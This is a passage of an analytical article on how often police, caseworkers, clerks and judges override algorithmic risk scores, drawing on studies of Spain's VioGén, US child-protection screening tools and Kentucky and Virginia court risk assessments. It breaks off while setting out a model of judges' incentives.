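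At one point Eticas writes that 95 per cent of *officers* chose not to alter the score, but the finding is that officers left it unchanged in 95 per cent of *cases*. That doesn't show how many officers changed scores, since a few sceptical officers could have made all the changes, or every officer could have raised the score in one case in twenty.

Two accounts suggest a change over time, but neither includes numbers. Police and government officials told The New York Times that officers were sceptical of VioGén at first and that it later became part of everyday work. Eticas cites a 2020 source for the claim that officers relied more on the automatic result as the pandemic added to their workload. Both accounts fit the idea that pressure and routine reduce overrides. Checking them would require the ministry to publish yearly figures on how often officers raised the level on each version of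 the form.

### What 55 low scores among 98 homicides can show

The New York Times also examined a Spanish judicial agency's reports, published almost every year from 2010 to 2022, which gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The ministry counts 247 women killed after a VioGén assessment since 2007, but declined to disclose their risk levels.

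The tool's error rate can't be calculated from the 56 per cent figure, because the 98 cases include only women who died and leave out those who received the same levels and survived. About 83 per cent of active cases in 2024 were at negligible or low risk. If the levels were unrelated to homicide, about 81 of the 98 women would have come from that group, but only 55 did. Relative to their numbers, women at the higher levels died nearly four times as often as women at the lower ones. This comparison is rough because the active cases of one year are not the same population as the women assessed over the whole period.

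Catanzaro describes a leaked judicial document showing that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor had a low or unspecified risk level. That is about what a score unrelated to homicide would produce, since 94 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels at the end of 2015. But fifteen deaths are too few to show whether the score is related to homicide.

The ministry objects to judging VioGén by these deaths, because some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. In addition, the tool was originally meant to predict further violence of any kind. The ministry says that 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Even these women's ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since "low" may be an accurate rating for a group in which 14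 in every 100 women are attacked again.

Judging the officers requires knowing what evidence they had, or could have obtained, when they accepted the risk level. The New York Times reported some of these details in the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The officer entered her answers, VioGén returned "low", and the police accepted it. Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours said the police never interviewed them, as did staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. The police haven't released her assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether those interviews would have changed an answer on the form. But if the officer never learned what the neighbours and staff knew, she had less reason to raise the risk level.

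Judges are supposed to be a second check on the police assessment, but they can rely on the same score. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk level and her husband's lack of a criminal history. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

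The women often can't contest their risk level because they don't know it. In Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, only 35 per cent of the women interviewed had been told their level. Eticas found them with the help of a survivors' organisation, so the share among all women who report violence may differ. One woman, Luz, told The New York Times that she had left things out of her reports out of fear and shame, and that her level rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

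### Newer versions change what officers have left to override

The 2019 form added an estimate of the risk of homicide to the existing estimate of the risk of further violence. A high homicide result automatically raises the overall risk level, and the program can also flag the case to judges and prosecutors as one "of special relevance". Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told Catanzaro that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change. Eticas's figures for active cases show a slower rise, from 0.45 per cent at high risk in 2018 to 0.65 per cent in 2019 and 0.83 per cent in 2021.

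Some of these automatic increases probably replaced ones that officers would have made themselves. In that case, overrides would have fallen even if officers were reading files as carefully as before.

A further version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. According to the statistical bulletin *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (May 2026), VioGén-2 has four risk levels, from low to extreme, each with compulsory protection measures. It drops the negligible level, which held 45 per cent of active cases in 2021, so officers no longer need to raise women from negligible to low. An override rate for VioGén-2 would therefore be comparable with the 2014 figure only if the older data excluded those overrides.

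### Polish clerks and the unemployed

Clerks in Polish job centres changed the software's result even less often. From 2014 a program used an interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

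These reasons would call for different remedies. More staff might help a clerk who has no time, but wouldn't persuade one who trusts the computer's result over her own judgment. Another clerk may disagree with the profile but accept it because she fears her supervisor and the recommendation protects her from blame. The override rate is low, but it doesn't show how many clerks had each reason, and there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

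The scheme ended because of a challenge to its legal basis, and the clerks' overrides played no visible part. Poland's human-rights ombudsman took the rules to the Constitutional Tribunal, which held in 2018 that a ministerial regulation was not enough to govern this use of people's data. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

### When only a rejection needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool through freedom-of-information requests, says officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The extra work could discourage officials from rejecting recommendations, but the requirement alone doesn't show how often they reject them.

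In an invented example, an official sees 50 recommendations a day and disagrees with six of them, two strongly and four mildly. Each rejection requires a ten-minute explanation, so rejecting all six would take her an hour. If she rejects only the two that worry her most, her override rate is 4 per cent instead of 12. No manager has told her to agree, and the log records the four cases she doubted in the same way as the 44 she agreed with.

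This arrangement alone produces a low override rate from the first day, and the rate falls only if something else changes. The office might give her 70 cases a day, making it harder to find an hour for writing. Or she might notice that nobody reads her explanations and decide they aren't worth ten minutes.

Written reasons help an agency learn from overrides, but it could also ask for them when officials accept the software's result. Eticas recommended that Spanish officers add a professional justification to every VioGén score, including those they leave unchanged. Officers with 100 cases might soon paste the same sentence into each file. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would take less time, and officials would have some incentive to think about every case because they wouldn't know which ones would be chosen.

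### Do people trust a score more because a computer made it?

Officials may accept the software's result so often to avoid effort or because they trust computers. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested the second explanation in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a secondary school's board and choosing which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. They told a random half that the scores came from an algorithm and the other half that they came from human consultants.

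The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score over the evaluation. If people defer to a score because it comes from a computer, more of them should have dismissed her in the algorithm group.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the human experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
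| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two studies, the difference was small enough to be chance, even after Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the samples. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the human experts. In all three studies, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or a human expert.

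The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch surname for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for a two-sided test). The algorithm also did not make the bias worse. The gap was 1 percentage point when the score came from an algorithm and almost 7 when it came from human experts, though the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

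Among the civil servants the pattern reversed, with 5.0 per cent following a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 per cent following one for the Dutch teacher. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants warier of both algorithms and discrimination. In support of this, the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms showed no significant distrust of the algorithm's score (6.9 against 8.8 per cent). But the participants may also have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a panel with government links.

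These results are evidence against the idea that officials accept a score merely because a computer produced it. They are much less help in explaining why Spanish officers raise so few levels. The experiment put the contradicting evidence next to the score, whereas a police officer may have to go and find a neighbour to interview. Participants could reject the score with one answer, and doing so created no further work for them. They also made only one decision, so they could not grow used to the tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials might defer more after long experience with a system that performs well, and they recommend testing this in experiments with repeated decisions.

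## Child-protection screening in US counties

When someone in the United States reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, staff at the county's child-protection agency decide whether to "screen in" the report, which leads to an investigation or a milder assessment. If they screen it out, they usually do nothing more. A needless investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family, while a missed one can leave a child in danger. Families often never learn that the agency received a report and screened it out, as Grimon and Mills (2026) note in *Better Together?*, so nobody in the home can appeal. If a risk score contributes to a wrong decision not to investigate, the screeners are best placed to catch the mistake.

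Several counties have given screeners such a score since 2016. It runs from 1 to 20 and usually represents the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a trial, a score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5 per cent, 15 meant 14 per cent and 20 meant 48 per cent.

The developers build the score from existing records, mainly the family's earlier contact with child services. They leave out the new allegation, which screeners always have and are legally required to consider. A child with fresh burns can therefore get a very low score if the agency has no record of the family. The trial county trained its staff on this point before introducing the tool. State law required screeners to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse whatever the score, while a long family history didn't justify a visit if the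 new report didn't amount to abuse or neglect.

Counties differ in who can depart from the score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a caseworker gathers information, recommends a decision and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score and makes the final decision. Scores from 15 to 20 are labeled "high risk". Until late 2018, the tool labeled a report a "mandatory" screen-in if the estimated risk of removal reached 18. Only supervisors could override that label, and they had to document why. In the Colorado counties that researchers have studied, teams of caseworkers decide together and are not bound by any score. An override rate is hard to define there because a score of 12, for example, is not tied to a recommended decision. Researchers instead compare teams' decisions with and without the score.

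### Departures from the score in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors in Allegheny screened out 21.0 per cent of the children whom the tool had marked as mandatory screen-ins. That is a high override rate for a mandatory label, and the paperwork evidently didn't prevent it. The label was also common. Between August 2016, when the tool went live, and May 2018, it applied to 29.3 per cent of the children in reports that staff could choose to screen in or out.

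For much of that time, until December 2017, a fault made the tool display wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

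Staff could have produced this result without noticing the fault. A caseworker who reads the family's file and listens to the caller forms a view based on the facts of the case, and that view will tend to conflict with a score that isn't based on them. The finding is good evidence that staff were still weighing cases independently. But it covers only the tool's first 17 months, and although staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may still have followed many of them.

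Cheng and colleagues used the same county's data to study how staff decisions affected racial disparities. They compared the actual decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
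| Score alone, same period (imaginary rule) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The gap under the rule is more than twice the gap in the real decisions. Cheng and colleagues describe this as workers reducing the disparity, but the reduction is relative to a rule that no county had adopted. Compared with the same office's decisions before the tool, the gap narrowed by only about 2 points, and other things may also have changed.

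The comparison is more useful as a measure of staff independence. Of all Black children, staff screened out about 22 per cent whom the rule would have screened in, and screened in another 13 per cent whom it would have screened out. They therefore departed from the rule for more than a third of these children. This only approximates an override rate, because Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores. A caseworker who followed a wrong score shown on the screen may count as having disagreed. The 21.0 per cent for mandatory labels may have the same problem.

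Disagreement with the score does not prove good judgment either. The score was better than the staff's decisions at predicting removals and repeat reports, the outcomes its developers had trained it on. But when Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021, they found that staff were trying to judge the whole report, including the child's immediate safety, rather than predict those outcomes. Staff also adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. Removal is also an imperfect test of who was right, because it depends partly on whether the agency chose to investigate.

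### What teams do with a score they can ignore

To separate the tool's effect from other changes, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022, so that staff could see scores for some families and not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children. About 170 staff took part, in teams of about five that discussed each report until they agreed. Staff did not have to consult the score, but teams wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

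The chance of an investigation barely varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it, and the total number of investigations didn't change. If the teams had deferred to the score, they would have investigated more children with high scores and fewer with low ones.

The tool still seems to have helped. Children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance but not the index. Teams also seem to have made better choices about which cases to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score and 6 per cent when it hadn't.

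The teams' notes may explain how the score improved decisions without pulling them towards itself. When the score was available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and likewise to use words that compare the new report with the family's past, such as "prior" or "current". Grimon and Mills think that a ready summary of the family's history saved effort, which teams then put into examining the new allegation. The notes vary a lot in quality, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the tool made staff focus more on facts that the software didn't have, which is the opposite of what happens when evidence pathways close.

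Recordings from another Colorado county give a less favourable picture of how teams treat a score. Douglas County introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Soon afterwards, the county filmed screening meetings for researchers. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), by Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, analyses transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports. Only some teams had access to scores, and those teams were supposed to look at them after a first discussion.

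Teams welcomed a score that matched their view and moved on to the next report. They found mid-range scores useless because they had to decide yes or no, and an 8 or a 12 didn't point either way. When a score contradicted them, they mostly explained it away, arguing that the tool lacked context or gave too much weight to old events or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. In the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a team changed in response to a high score.

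Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did leave out the new allegation. Others were based on guesswork. Some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials, and teams often talked as if parents' criminal records affected the score, which they didn't. Frequent disagreement with a tool can therefore be partly due to staff misunderstanding it.

Eiermann and colleagues found no case in the transcripts of a team questioning a score that agreed with its own view, a weakness that an override rate would not measure. If a team overlooks a danger and the score is also low, the score gives the team a reason to stop looking. That reassurance could let a mistake through even though the team reached its view first and so did not defer to the score. The researchers also caution that staff knew someone was filming them, which may have made them more careful to show their reasoning.

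Scores can influence decisions more when officials use them to prioritise cases than when they use them to screen allegations. Supervisors can rank cases directly by estimated risk, whereas a screening team has to turn the estimate into a yes or no about a particular allegation. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, so following the score more closely was apparently an improvement.

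### A score that teams consulted more and followed less

Most of these studies can't show whether a tool's influence grows or shrinks with use. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) comes closest. It examines a large county in the western United States that launched a tool on 16 December 2021. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour for up to four reports. Because of a technical limit in the county's case-management system, they could see the tool's scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

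Teams that used the score investigated a smaller share of low- and medium-risk reports. The difference was about 9 percentage points after adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the type of report, and 14 to 15 points without adjustment. The investigation rate for high-risk reports changed less. Haim and Vaithianathan also compared reports on either side of each boundary between the tool's colour-coded categories. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams investigated reports on the red side of the orange-red boundary more often than those on the orange side.

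They say the effects were modest and faded after the early months, a pattern researchers have also seen among judges. Teams consulted the tool more often over the same period, so if the effects did fade, staff were deferring to the score less and letting it change fewer decisions.

The evidence for this fading is weaker than one might expect from the size of the dataset. The county's records contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child named in a report, but the main estimates of the tool's effect use only 6,845 of them. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the fading but don't tabulate it. Morning and afternoon sessions also differed after the launch, when morning teams screened in 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk score was the same.

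The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences design, which measures how far mornings and afternoons already differed before the launch and subtracts that difference. The paper's abstract says the study used this design, but the limitations section says the data ruled it out, because unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell the sessions apart throughout the period. The results therefore depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. One unadjusted comparison shows the opposite, with teams screening in 46 per cent of reports when they consulted the score and 39 per cent when they didn't.

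If the difference between mornings and afternoons faded, the cause would also be ambiguous. In an invented example, teams at first investigate 40 per cent of low-risk reports in the morning, with the score, and 49 per cent in the afternoon, without it. A year later the two rates are equal. If both are 49 per cent, teams have started to ignore the score. If both are 40 per cent, they have learned what kind of family gets a low score and now act on that even when they can't see the score, so the tool has more influence than before. Haim and Vaithianathan mention both possibilities, and add that the score may have become less accurate after the pandemic. They doubt that staff had time to learn to predict the score, since each person screened reports only a few times a month. The county's overall screening rates also showed no clear break after the launch, which fits slightly better with teams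 increasingly ignoring the score.

In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the benefit to children was similar in the first three quarters and absent in the last. However, the hospital data ended in June 2022, so children who entered the trial late had little time to be admitted to hospital. The apparent fading is therefore very little evidence of how staff were using the score.

Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for agencies in the fading effect. A tool that staff can ignore may change nothing, so a tool may need a rule behind it to change decisions. They suggest that a county could presume every high-risk report deserves an investigation unless the team overrides the presumption and gives its reasons. This would resemble Allegheny's mandatory label. It would also make disagreement more work than agreement, as the UK Home Office does with its immigration tool, and any resulting drop in overrides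 would come from the rule rather than from erosion.

### "Routinized deference" in national data

The main evidence on the other side comes from the working paper *Routinized Deference*, in which Wu (2025) argues that screening tools have weakened the judgment of child-protection agencies. Wu uses national case records from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties before and after they adopted a tool with counties that hadn't adopted one. The main outcome is the substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports in which the investigator concludes that maltreatment took place.

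After adoption, substantiation rates fell by about 15 per cent. Counties didn't carry out more investigations, but the average investigation took 7.36 days (about 14 per cent) longer. Substantiation rates fell only for reports from professionals such as teachers and doctors, which are usually more productive, and didn't change for reports from other people. The declines were similar for white and non-white families.

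Wu's explanation is "routinized deference", in which staff under time pressure accept the software's recommendation by default and shift from analysing cases to verifying results and handling exceptions. A screener who relies on a score built from family history will sometimes pass over a teacher's well-founded report about a family with no record, and send an investigator to a family with a long record and no current problem. Investigators then find problems less often. This would explain the drop among professional reports in particular, because careful reading used to help screeners judge those reports.

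The argument is coherent, but it relies on what investigators find weeks later to infer how screeners think. Wu measures the number of investigations, their length and their results. These measures don't show which score a screener saw, whether she departed from it or how long she considered the report. Deference to the score could produce the same numbers, but so could other causes.

Investigators, rather than screeners, decide whether to substantiate a report. In Allegheny, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The same was true in Grimon and Mills's trial. In such counties, the score can lower the substantiation rate only by changing which reports investigators receive. Something unrelated to the score could also lower the rate by changing the investigations themselves.

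A change in how counties classify cases could also lower the substantiation rate. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, screened-in reports go either to a formal investigation, which must end in a finding, or to an informal assessment, which needn't. Suppose a county looks into 300 reports and substantiates 60, or 20 per cent. If it later sends nine of those 60 to the informal track, and the statistics still count them as investigated, the rate drops to 17 per cent, a relative fall of 15 per cent with no decline in judgment. Haim and Vaithianathan report that use of the score shifted some lower-risk cases to the informal track, though this shift disappears in their most fully adjusted estimates. Whether reclassification affects Wu's result depends on how Wu counted such cases.

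Counties that buy new software may also be making other changes. Douglas County's screen-in rate fell by 8 to 10 per cent between 2020 and 2025, while the agency was trying to reduce the excessive reporting of families of colour. A comparison with other counties can't separate the tool's effect from that of a reform that began at about the same time.

The randomised trial doesn't share this weakness, and its result points the other way. When teams could see the score, investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited. An injury isn't the same as a substantiated report, and one county may be unusual. Still, if access to a score generally led screeners to overlook strong reports, the trial should have shown some sign of it. Wu's figures are best read as evidence that something went wrong, or at least changed, in counties that adopted these tools, but they don't yet show that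 staff deferred to them.

### The same counties and the same developers

These studies are less independent of one another than their number suggests. The table leaves out Northampton, where the supervisors had a different task.

| Study | County | Tool introduced | Period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova | Allegheny, Pennsylvania | August 2016 | Includes the fault of 2016–17 |
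| Cheng and colleagues | Allegheny, Pennsylvania | August 2016 | January 2015 to May 2018, interviews in July 2021 |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Douglas, Colorado | February 2019 | Soon after introduction |
| Grimon and Mills | Unnamed, Colorado | November 2020 | November 2020 to March 2022 |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Unnamed, western US | December 2021 | October 2020 to September 2023 |
| Wu | Counties across the US | Various dates | 2010 to 2023 |

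The two Allegheny studies cover the same office in overlapping years, so they count as one case. The two unnamed counties are different places, since their tools started more than a year apart and Black children made up about 4 per cent of the sample in one and 17 per cent in the other. Neither can be Douglas County, which already had its tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists Larimer and Arapahoe as the other Colorado counties with such tools, so they are the obvious candidates, but the researchers haven't confirmed this and the list may be incomplete. Wu's national data may include all of these counties.

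Rhema Vaithianathan, co-author of the study of mornings and afternoons, helped to develop the tools in Allegheny, in Douglas and in Grimon and Mills's county. All three reduce a family's history to a score from 1 to 20. Caseworkers' usual objection is that the score reflects only the past. That objection wouldn't apply to software that reads the caller's account, so staff might find such a tool much harder to challenge.

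### Why staff kept their own judgment

Wu's findings may differ from those of the county studies partly because of when staff see the score. In Allegheny the caseworker makes a recommendation before running the tool, and in Douglas the team discusses the report before opening the score. People who have already stated a view have a reason to defend it when the score disagrees. The county studies may therefore describe offices with an unusually good procedure, while Wu's average includes offices where the score appears first. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the order.

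Group decisions may help for a similar reason. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that automation bias is less of a worry when a team discusses every report. A caseworker who doubts a score can tell colleagues, and the group shares the blame if the decision turns out badly. But discussion may not be necessary for independent judgment, since Allegheny has no such teams and its staff still often departed from the score.

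Caseload is central to Wu's account, but the county studies don't fit it well. Teams in Douglas spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including less than 3 minutes on the initial deliberation. Teams in Haim and Vaithianathan's county had about 15 minutes. Allegheny makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Staff in these offices were already working quickly and still disagreed with the score. Much heavier pressure might change that, but none of the studies compared busy and quiet periods.

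Experience is harder to rule out. Most of the staff in these studies had probably learned to screen reports before they had a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which examines a child-abuse hotline, finds that senior workers are far more likely than others to screen in a report, even after controlling for the score and other features of the case. What they learned on the job evidently affects their decisions separately from the software. If that knowledge comes from years of screening without a score, an office could lose it gradually as people retire, even if no individual became more deferential to the score.

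Management can also push staff toward or away from relying on a tool's score. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on a different risk-assessment tool in state child-welfare agencies. Its instructions didn't explain how to combine the score with clinical judgment, so each agency had to work this out for itself. Some workers manipulated the tool to get the result they wanted. Others escalated cases because of the tool, although they probably wouldn't have judged the families to be at risk on their own.

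The most important difference between the studies may be how long the tools had been in use. The records of screening decisions in Allegheny and the two unnamed counties cover less than two years after each tool's launch, and the Douglas recordings come from the start of its trial. Wu's data could include up to seven years of use in Allegheny. If deference takes three or four years to develop, the county studies would have missed it and Wu's average might partly reflect it. However, Allegheny staff interviewed by Cheng and colleagues in 2021 had worked with the tool for up to five years and still described correcting for its limits, although this evidence comes from their own accounts rather than a count of decisions.

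None of the studies compares long-term users with first-time users, so none estimates the habituation effect. Allegheny County could partly estimate it from its own records. Supervisors there overrode 21.0 per cent of mandatory labels in the tool's first two years, a baseline that few agencies have. The county replaced the first version of the tool in November 2018, dropping data on public benefits and adding birth records, so a fair comparison over time would have to start with the new version and stop at the next change. If supervisors overrode fewer labels each year while the tool's error rate and the mix of families stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of erosion.

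## Judges and job counsellors who keep overriding, and what their overrides are worth

Courts have some of the best records of how overrides change over time. In many US courts, a judge who sets bail or passes sentence gets a recommendation based on a risk score and may depart from it, much as a benefits official can. Courts aren't administrative agencies, though, and judges are more independent than caseworkers. Studies of these decisions in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges came to rely on the scores less.

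### Kentucky judges went back to money bail

In Kentucky in the early 2010s, a court employee interviewed each person booked into jail, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant could go home without paying money bail. Defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

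From March 2011 to mid-2013, the score came from a form with twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points. A missed court date, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" band, which ran from 6 to 13. One past felony conviction would add a point and make that person "high risk". The judge heard the band but not the score.

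House Bill 463, a state law that took effect in June 2011, required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. It also created a presumptive recommendation of no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which applied unless the judge gave a reason against it. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a judge could override this default by saying just a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

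The law professor Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used data on more than a million criminal cases to measure the law's effects. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but only slightly more people got out of jail. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants who didn't have to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants actually released rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, all of these defendants would have been released, a rise of 37 points. The 13-point and 4-point increases probably differ because many defendants can pay bail, so waiving it doesn't change whether they leave jail.

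Even the change in bail setting faded, with more than half of the initial effect gone by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Overrides therefore became more common, instead of eroding, as judges gained experience with the recommendation. Old habits are a plausible explanation, but Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 form in mid-2013, about halfway through the period. If the next tool put different people in the lower risk bands, judges could have overridden it more often without changing how they decided.

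Much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, rather than about particular defendants. The recommendation to waive money bail covered 90 per cent of cases, but judges had waived it in only 32 per cent before the law took effect. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, instead of below 14. Judges had been waiving money bail for 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, so if none had changed their practice, the override rate would have started at 69 per cent. According to the American Constitution Society, the median Kentucky judge overrode the default about two thirds of the time. With the cut-off at 4, the same decisions would have produced a much lower override rate.

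### Virginia judges had an aim the score left out

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Judges received a recommendation to divert those below a certain score to another punishment, but followed it less than half the time.

The scores did have some influence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores were just above or below the cut-off for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find the scores useful.

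The judges had some grounds for that view. The scores left total incarceration of nonviolent offenders unchanged, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even the tool the researchers built themselves under ideal conditions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

Judges also disagreed with the tool about young people. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency, since they consider young people less culpable. After courts adopted the scores, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. If judges had fully complied with the tool, the increase would have been 15 points. An auditor who checked only whether judges predicted reoffending correctly would count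 many of these overrides as mistakes, though the judges may have understood the risk.

Some of the leniency is harder to defend. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Albright likewise found that, at the same level of risk, Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation to waive money bail more often when the defendant was Black.

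### A recommendation can matter apart from the prediction

The Kentucky law let researchers study a recommendation separately from the prediction behind it, which estimated how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. The legislature could have attached a different recommendation to the same estimate.

Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and the state calculated it the same way until mid-2013. If a recommendation to waive bail mattered only as information, it should have changed nothing, because a judge who knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more from it. Albright tested this on about 131,000 initial bail decisions, excluding minor offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. Relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage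 points (about 50 per cent) more likely to avoid money bail.

She then looked at defendants close to the cut-off, who had almost the same score but different recommendations. Before the law, those just below 14 points were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. They had a milder label, and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, and is about 40 per cent of the rate at which defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, which was 16 per cent.

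This estimate may be too high, because some judges may have ignored risk levels until the law made them compulsory. To correct for this, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

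The correction assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both boundaries. A simpler check doesn't need that assumption. People charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors also became about 15 points more likely to avoid money bail, although any judge would have recognised them as low-risk without a label.

### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to the judge personally. In her model, a judge can face criticism for keeping someone in jail or for letting someone out. Let *q* be the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of detaining him. Let *p* be the probability that he misses court or is arrested again if she waives bail, and *M* what this would cost her. She sets money bail if

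*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*.

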